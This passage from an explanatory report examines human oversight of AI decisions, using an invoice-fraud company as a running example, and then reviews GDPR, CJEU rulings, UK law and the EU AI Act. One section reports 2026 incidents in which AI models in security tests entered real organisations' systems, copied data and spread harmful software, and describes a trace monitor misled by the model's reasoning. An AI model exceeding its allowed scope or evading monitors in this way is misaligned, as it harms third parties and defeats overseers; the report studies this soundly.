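Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. If they do, clerks might concentrate on recognising the planted invoices. The researchers suggest giving clerks who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. If every clerk misses the same kind of error, the company should probably change the screen.

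### What laboratory studies cannot show about daily work

Most experiments last minutes or hours, so they can't measure boredom months into a job or a slow loss of skill. They also contain far more errors than most companies would tolerate. Half the answers in Palod's experiment were wrong, and participants had a reason to be suspicious from the start. A clerk who sees one bad score in 500 may be much less alert, so laboratory results may overstate how well people catch errors at work.

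In other respects, the experiments may underestimate how well people catch a model's errors. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't verify the answers, while a clerk can telephone the supplier or ask a colleague. Many experiments use paid online volunteers, who tended to gain less from AI than other participants in the 2026 meta-analysis. People at work may also learn how a model tends to behave. Only ten studies in the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) told participants during the main task how well they were doing.

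Experiments also tend to start when the output appears, but real oversight can start earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers did little live monitoring of their agents. The developers set up the agents in advance to avoid particular mistakes and revised their plans before work began. An experiment that counts only the errors found in finished work would miss the errors the developers prevented.

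Trials in real workplaces avoid many of these problems, but they are rare. The Swedish mammography trial measured how radiologists and AI performed together in routine screening, though it didn't test whether explanations helped. The invoice company could test this by showing explanations to a random half of its clerks for several months and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

### Whether a weak reviewer is worse than none

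Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. They rest on what he called "an uninterrogated assumption", that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies don't protect anyone from flawed algorithms, but they still "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", as *Humanwashing* quotes Green. Agencies can also escape accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

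The invoice company could make the same mistake. Suppose its risk committee would refuse to let a model with a 20% error rate hold payments on its own, but agrees if a clerk must approve each hold. If the clerk catches a quarter of the errors, 15% of cases still go wrong, not counting any good outputs the clerk rejects. The committee would have refused this system too if it had known that figure.

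*Humanwashing* extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, where a person receives readings from a machine and sends commands back. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means only that somebody keeps you informed. The paper argues that the phrase lets companies suggest that a person has control when that person may only be kept informed. It recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

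In the 2024 meta-analysis, where the AI was stronger than the person, combining the two gave worse results than the AI alone. But compared with people working alone, combinations gained more where the AI was stronger (g = 0.74). On the fake hotel reviews, the combination scored 69%, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 55% for people alone. The paper is less careful with this evidence, because it relies on the comparison with the AI alone to suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

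A reviewer may be worth having even if they slightly lower average accuracy, because they might still stop the rare closure that would ruin an honest supplier, and they can hear evidence that the model has no way to use. Green's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the company has to show that the reviewer stops such closures. Until it has, its risk committee should judge the system as if there were no reviewer.

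## How autonomy, scale and consequence change what is required

A clerk who catches a quarter of a model's errors could be a waste of money at stage A of the invoice example but well worth the salary at stage C, even if the model is the same. The clerk's value depends on how far the system acts without approval (autonomy), how many decisions it makes (scale), and how serious and hard to undo their effects are (consequence).

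Autonomy, scale and consequence vary independently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that a computer system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but autonomy and risk clearly don't rise together.

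At the invoice company, stage B and the original stage C are equally autonomous, but stage B makes far more decisions, and each error at stage C does far more harm. When the company required the head of payments to decide each closure, it reduced the agent's autonomy, but a wrong closure was still just as serious.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's remaining role. For account closures, the levels might look like this:

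| Level | User's role | How the company closes an account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The head of payments runs the inquiry and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the head of payments can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the inquiry and asks for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to close the account |
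| 5 | Observer | The agent closes the account, and the head of payments can only read the log or switch the agent off |

The redesign moved Stage C from level 5 to level 4. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a company can make even a very capable agent ask before acting. They consider level 4 ideal for large numbers of low-stakes decisions and level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work. By that standard, level 4 is a risky choice for account closures. It is defensible only if the head of payments reads the whole file and meets the other conditions of ownership.

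Scales like this are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines. The labels can be confusing, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists another scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng's scale the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A policy that allows "consultant-level agents" could therefore refer to either arrangement.

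Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy level by running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much involvement the agent needs in a test, but not how people handle its requests at work. If the head of payments approves every request, the agent is nominally at level 4 but close to level 5 in practice.

### When advice becomes the default

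Suppose the head of payments rejects one in five of the agent's proposals in January. The company corrects the agent's most common mistakes, and by June the rejection rate is one in fifty. The finance director sees that the reviews have become easy and gives the head of payments other work. Unreviewed proposals pile up, so in December someone changes the software to close an account if nobody has objected by the evening. Each step seemed reasonable, but nobody decided that the agent should close accounts by itself.

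Anthropic's study found a similar change among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

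That is plausible for programmers, who can often undo a bad change. But the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and if the decision is to close an account, stepping in afterwards is too late.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve actions without reading them or that the agent makes few mistakes. To tell which, the company needs to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action when the human supervisor can't be reached. This would have prevented the December change, because the account would have stayed open when nobody answered the proposal.

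If the agent then closes an honest supplier's account, the company may blame the agent's "autonomous" behaviour. Medsker and Virmani (2026) object in *The accountability vacuum* that this explanation hides the decisions people made about the system's permissions and use. Here, the relevant decision is the one about unanswered proposals.

### One error in a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a clerk who wrongly rejects 1% of honest suppliers, and the clerks err independently. An honest supplier that applies to all of them can expect about 10 rejections, give or take a few. Now suppose all the companies use copies of one model with the same 1% error rate. The supplier will be accepted everywhere or rejected everywhere. The average is still 10 rejections, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread around that average, is very different:

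separate clerks: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3

copies of one model: 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99

A supplier rejected by 10 of its 1,000 possible customers still has 990 others, but has none left if all 1,000 reject it. Similarly, within one company, a model that mistakes mergers for fraud may hold every invoice from a merged supplier for weeks. If twenty clerks had checked the invoices instead, one of them would probably have recognised the firm.

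Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

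Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Random ranking is an extreme comparison, because weak applicants should do badly at many firms. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that two models may fail on the same questions merely because those questions are hard, so how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on how much we expect from independent models. Still, shared errors can do harm even when the shared model is good. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group's decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if it is more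 accurate for each member alone.

The company can at least correct a copied error everywhere at once. It can search its records for merged suppliers, release their payments and repair the model in an afternoon, whereas twenty clerks with different bad habits would each need retraining. At stage C, the company has already closed the affected accounts by the time the search finds them.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using a second model to check the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked errors it shared with them as correct. Before relying on such a checker, the company should test it on known errors from the first model.

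### When review pays for itself

A rough calculation with invented figures can show where human review is worth the cost. A company receives 10,000 invoices a day, and its model flags 300 of them, 100 wrongly. Checking an invoice takes five minutes, and a reviewer costs €40 an hour. Checking every invoice would take about 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 people. Checking only the flagged ones takes 25 hours, or about three people, and costs €1,000. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong flags, which is optimistic given the experiments on how well people catch errors.

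At stage C the agent proposes five closures a day, one of them wrong, and someone spends two hours on each.

daily gain = (errors × share caught × cost of an error) − cost of review

| | Stage A: place in the queue | Stage B: held payment | Stage C: closed account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per day | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of an error | €2 | €150 | €50,000 |
| Average saving from review | €120 | €9,000 | €30,000 |
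| Cost of review | €1,000 | €1,000 | €400 |
| Daily gain | −€880 | €8,000 | €29,600 |

The €2 at stage A is the value of the three minutes a clerk loses on a harmless invoice. Checking a flag takes five minutes, so review at that stage would take more time than it saves. At stage B, review would be worth its cost even if reviewers caught only 7 of the 100 wrong holds.

At stage C, review would pay for itself if it stopped one wrong closure in every 125 files, provided it did so before the closure took effect. A third hour on each file would cost another €200 a day, which the company would recover by stopping one more wrong closure in every 250 files. The main constraint is therefore time rather than money. Five files a day at two hours each take ten hours, which is too much for the head of payments alone, so the company needs a second decision owner or an agent that proposes fewer closures.

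The €8,000 gain at stage B disappears if the reviewers also release 10 of the 200 invoices that the model was right to hold, and each costs the company €800. The catch rate may also fall on a busy day, because if the model flags 600 invoices, the same three reviewers have only two and a half minutes for each.

Checking the 9,700 unflagged invoices as well would cost about €32,000 a day. At the same catch rate, this would save money only if those invoices contained more than €54,000 of fraud a day. The company could use the random sample of low-scored invoices it already needs to see whether the amount is close to that.

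### What the calculation leaves out

The supplier bears most of the €150 cost of a wrong hold. If the company bears only €10 of it, review saves the company €600 a day but costs it €1,000. A company that counts only its own losses would stop the reviews, although they prevent €9,000 of harm a day. The calculation is useful only if the company first decides to count the supplier's losses.

Putting the harm of a wrong closure at €50,000 also assumes that money can make up for it. Some of the harm may be permanent, for example if a workshop that relied on one big customer goes out of business. An irreversible action can also prevent a company from using information that arrives later. If the supplier's letter from its bank arrives on Thursday, a company that held the payments on Tuesday can still use it, but one that closed the account may not be able to. This is a reason to hold payments during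 an inquiry even when a closure looks likely.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million, that is still about 8,000 actions.

Rare disasters are easy to miss because they may not appear in a company's records. At 100 wrong holds a day, the company makes about 25,000 in a working year. Suppose one in 50,000 ruins a supplier and causes €5 million of harm. That would happen about once every two years and raise the average cost of a wrong hold from €150 to €250. A manager who estimates the average from a year without such a case would miss the extra €100.

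Finally, the calculation leaves out what the company owes the supplier. Suppose a wrong closure costs a very small supplier €300. If one closure in five is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, reading the file saves €36 on average, but the two hours of work cost €80. By cost alone, the company should close the account without reading the file. But the company is treating the supplier as a fraud, and the supplier can reasonably expect somebody to hear its side first.

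Everyone who faces a serious accusation should get a minimum of attention, even if the company could do more good by spending the €80 on suppliers with more to lose. That possibility could justify a shorter review for small accounts, or a rule that the agent leaves them open, but it doesn't justify closing them without a hearing. Once everyone has had the minimum, the calculation can help decide who gets more.

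### Four ways to keep people in control

Approving each decision is only one form of human control. The company can also inspect a sample of decisions, monitor the system as it runs, with the power to stop it, or have the system owner set limits in advance.

| Form of control | What it does well | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each decision | Stops a bad decision before it does harm | Large numbers, because reviewers tire and files pile up |
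| Sampling | Finds errors that recur | Gives no protection to cases outside the sample |
| Monitoring with a power to stop | Halts a failure that shows up in the totals | Misses single errors, and may be too slow |
| Limits set in advance | Caps the damage at any speed | Can't tell right from wrong within the limits |

Suppose the company checks 30 of the day's 300 holds at random. This costs €100, but the reviewers will find only about 6 of the 100 wrong holds. However, if confusion over mergers caused 20 of the holds, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a fault in the model than at protecting any one supplier.

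The value of a stop button depends on how quickly someone uses it:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes to notice and respond

If a faulty agent closes one account a minute and the engineer takes half an hour to respond, 30 suppliers lose their accounts. A limit of five closures a day would reduce that to five, even if the engineer were asleep, but it wouldn't stop the agent from closing the wrong accounts.

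IMDA describes a strict version of such limits at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This prevents the agent from transferring too much in total, but someone still has to notice if an employee's salary is wrong and the total is within the limit.

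Most companies will need a combination. Dayos, a software company that IMDA also describes, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's work on another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

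This division is sensible, though Dayos classes some access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access after two weeks, but the person will still have read the documents.

For the invoice company, sampling is enough at stage A. Stage B needs same-day review of the holds, an alarm for sudden increases, and a limit on how long the system can hold a payment by itself. At stage C, a person has to approve each closure, and a daily limit is useful in case the approval step fails.

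### Whether approval can work at machine speed

Some object that people can't approve every step an agent takes, because there are too many and they happen too fast. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. IMDA also calls continuous oversight of all agent work "impractical at scale" and warns that constant requests for approval make people less careful. Anthropic's data suggest that approval already becomes less common as work gets harder. People had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

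Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so this conclusion suits its business, but the objection is right that nobody needs to approve each step. The agent at stage C, for example, may open 200 documents before it proposes a closure.

The objection is much weaker for decisions. The company closes five accounts a day, and no supplier relationship has to end within a second, so the company can make the agent wait. When speed does matter, such as when a fraudster is about to collect a payment, the agent can immediately hold the money, which is reversible, and leave a person to decide whether to close the account.

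A company that approves only the important decisions needs a way to identify them. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise them, so listing them in the software is safer than relying on the agent's judgment. Small actions can also add up to a large one. An agent that may hold any invoice for ten days could do so with every invoice one supplier sends over two months, with much the same effect as closing the supplier's account. The software should therefore also require approval when the holds on one supplier reach a certain total.

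### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's government launched its framework for agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026 and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

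The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare users to take responsibility. It treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. More autonomy makes errors more likely, while their impact depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions and whether the agent can change data or only read it.

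IMDA also separates autonomy from what it calls "action-space", the actions an agent's tools and permissions allow. The company could therefore let its agent choose how to investigate suppliers but give it no tool for closing accounts.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own checkpoints. It prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions, which an agent may not follow. If an agent must not use a tool, for example, the company should block the tool.

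The framework mostly suits the invoice company, but some of its advice needs care. IMDA wants requests for approval to be short and easy to read. That makes sense when an agent needs approval to open a database, but the head of payments can't own a closure after reading a short summary. IMDA does say that companies can require a written justification for high-risk approvals. It also warns that speed and volume make other risks worse, but its list of risk factors doesn't include the number of decisions an agent makes. A company that used only the list might give an agent that holds one payment a day the same risk rating as one that holds 300.

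IMDA also leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. At stages B and C, most of that risk falls on suppliers, who have no part in the decision.

### What an explanation could repair after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

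The designers of these tests had allowed the models great autonomy because they expected no consequences outside the simulation. In each run, a model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. The open connection changed the consequences without anyone noticing, much as the invoice company changes the consequences of the same score by connecting it to its payment system.

The review afterwards was valuable. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, found the open connection, notified the affected organisations and began helping them repair the damage. The two organisations Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July hadn't detected anything, so without the review they might never have known. But the review couldn't undo the incidents, some of which dated from April. The models had already copied data, and in one case harmful software that a model had published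 ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. In September it acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had rerun the most worrying case from different points with altered evidence, much as the invoice company can rerun its agent without the colleague's email. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now attribute its behaviour partly to biased reasoning, but they couldn't find a single root cause.

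According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. Reading the reasoning traces as the model worked might not have been enough either. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reviews such traces after a run, but the monitor missed the most worrying case because the trace led it to conclude that nothing was real.

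Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. The models were told that they had no internet access, but nothing in the system blocked it. But isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A test like that needs other limits on what the model can do, and someone who can stop the test while it is running.

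## What the law asks for

A company's legal duty to explain an AI output, or to put a person in charge of it, usually depends on circumstances such as a serious effect on somebody or a refusal of credit. Few laws impose either duty merely because the company uses AI. The invoice company can therefore owe a full explanation to one supplier and none to another, even if it held both payments for the same reason.

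The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to people but not to companies, because data about a company isn't personal data. If one of those suppliers is a self-employed carpenter and the other is a carpentry firm with twenty employees, the carpenter can use the GDPR to ask about a held payment, but the firm can't. The clerks can also use it to ask about the model that ranks them.

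### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

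At stage A, Article 22 doesn't apply, because a place in the clerks' queue has no significant effect on the carpenter. At stage B, a one-day hold probably isn't significant either, but a month-long hold could be. Article 22 is meant for decisions like the one at the original stage C, where the agent closes the account by itself and a carpenter who depends on the company could lose most of their income.

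In the redesigned stage C, the head of payments decides each closure, so the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warn that token human involvement doesn't count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions are close to those for owning a decision.

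If the head of payments meets them, the carpenter loses the rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the closure. That makes sense if the head of payments really weighed the case, but the carpenter can't tell whether anyone read the file.

### When a score is already the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely ruled this out in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

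The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Without this ruling, the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would have owed none because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

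The court gave no figure for "strongly". If the head of payments accepts 49 of the agent's 50 proposals, the agent may have been right 49 times. The planted closures that test their judgment would be better evidence. If the head of payments also accepts most of the unjustified ones, the company will struggle to argue that the agent only gives advice.

The staff ranking is a more likely case. The GDPR's definition of profiling mentions predictions about a person's performance at work. If a manager dismisses whoever comes last, the ranking in effect determines who loses their job. The SCHUFA judgment concerned two separate organisations, so it fits best if an outside vendor produces the ranking. If the company produces it, a court could reach the same result by finding that the manager's part in the decision was only token. Either way, the company couldn't keep the ranking secret, because the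 GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions of this kind.

### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set out what a person can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company cited a trade secret and refused to add to what it had already told CK.

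It had told CK little that was useful. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that indicated very good credit, even though the refusal rested on an assessment that CK couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to supply a list of other scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

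The CJEU instead held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. If CK's score differed from the assessment the operator used, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain that assessment.

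The court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, because people can't argue effectively against it if they don't understand the reasons for it. In EU law, then, the main purpose of explaining an automated decision is to help someone get a useful hearing from a human, and the company must be able to provide both the explanation and the hearing.

"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, so one that merely sounds right wouldn't be enough. The judgment doesn't discuss particular methods, but a company would be unwise to rely on LIME alone, because LIME only approximates the model. The problem is worse at the original stage C, because the agent's reasoning trace may leave out the factor that decided the outcome. The company would then owe the carpenter an explanation that nobody can yet reliably extract from a language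 model. The model's complexity would be no excuse, so the company has a strong legal reason to have a person decide.

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual. But a single counterfactual can be true and still hide how the model treats other suppliers, or that it discriminates. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how. A list of every single change that would have released the payment would come much closer to that than one example.

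Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

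This procedure partly solves the problem of a company that explains itself selectively, because someone other than the company can inspect the model. But a person must still complain, and the authority must have the expertise to understand what the company gives it. A dispute can also take longer than a carpenter with a held invoice can wait. CK's was already before the courts in 2019, and the CJEU ruled in 2025.

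The invoice company might also worry that an honest explanation will help fraudsters avoid detection. The GDPR lets EU and national laws restrict these rights to prevent or detect crime if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, but the company can't restrict them through its own policy.

### Whether EU reform has changed Article 22

Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported four days later, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and negotiations can't start until it does.

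The Commission wanted to replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. The grounds for making such decisions would stay much the same, but the law would no longer word the rule as a right that people hold. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the Council had dropped this change.

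A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right. But it would make automation easier to justify, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, the carpenter might object that the company didn't need to automate a closure because the head of payments could have decided it. That objection would be much weaker under the draft.

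A change to another article could matter more to the clerks. People get explanations through the GDPR's right of access, and the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. A clerk who asks how the ranking works may well be preparing to challenge a dismissal. The June draft focuses instead on whether the company can show abusive intent, which would protect the clerk better. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that researchers for the European Trade Union Institute expect the Commission's proposal to weaken employees' data rights.

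### The United Kingdom

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since 5 February 2026. They cover decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a company must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

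The EU prohibits such decisions unless one of three exceptions applies. The UK now generally allows them if the company provides safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. A British company could therefore automate the carpenter's closure without showing that a contract made this necessary. It would have to tell the carpenter about the decision, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

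This puts most of the protection after the decision, which suits a payment hold better than a closed account.

The legislation doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, although ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify. A clerk who approves holds without reading them is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but it would be odd to call the clerk's involvement meaningful.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026 and was still consulting on it in June. The draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers tools a company builds as well as those it buys, so internal use is not exempt. It has separate sections on "solely" automated decisions, the information people must receive, and human intervention. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated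 decisions, which will draw on this guidance.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act focuses on how a system is used rather than on one person's data. Its strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

Fraud checks on suppliers are not on that list. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The invoice model is therefore probably not high-risk at any stage, even when an agent closes accounts. The carpenter's lawyer could argue that the model falls under another entry on the list, which covers systems for ending "work-related contractual relationships", but the carpentry firm couldn't use that argument.

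The staff ranking, by contrast, is on the list. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, and evaluating someone's performance at work from their personal data is profiling. The company therefore can't claim the exemption by arguing that the ranking only prepares for the manager's appraisal.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to:

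- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, they must inform workers and their representatives, so they could not use one to rank workers in secret.

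These articles go beyond naming an overseer and cover that person's authority, knowledge and means to act. "Support" might include enough time to read a file, although the Act doesn't say so. Neither article requires the overseer to own the decision, for example by answering to the clerk for a particular dismissal.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even then, the Act doesn't require the organisation to count how many wrong matches those two people catch. A company could train its overseers to recognise automation bias and still not know whether they ever stop an error.

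Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

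Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. A manager who dismisses a clerk after carefully considering the ranking still owes the clerk an explanation. The explanation must cover the decision itself, so a chart of the model's feature attributions wouldn't be enough. If the manager overrode the ranking for some clerks but not for this one, the clerk has a good reason to ask why.

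### The delay to the AI Act

Most of these duties have not started. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an amendment published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 took effect three days later. It is separate from the pending GDPR reform, which has a similar name. The amendment moved the high-risk duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties for products already covered by EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028.

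The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the difficulties to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since Article 14 requires "effective" oversight and companies need some way to judge what is effective. But the delay also leaves a gap because, as Orrick explains, systems that reach the market before the new date come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

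If the company buys its staff ranking in 2027 and leaves it essentially unchanged, it may avoid the high-risk duties for years. This gives it a reason to avoid large improvements to the system, which the lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

The amendment also weakened a duty that affects how much reviewers know. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A company can meet the new duty by offering a course, even if the clerks who take it still can't recognise a bad score.

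### Credit and bank models in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, but federal law has required lenders to explain credit denials since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do this. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

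The law lets a lender refuse an applicant without a person making or reviewing the decision, as long as the lender gives proper reasons. This is the clearest legal example of an explanation afterwards being enough, and it works partly because a refused applicant can often correct an error or try another lender.

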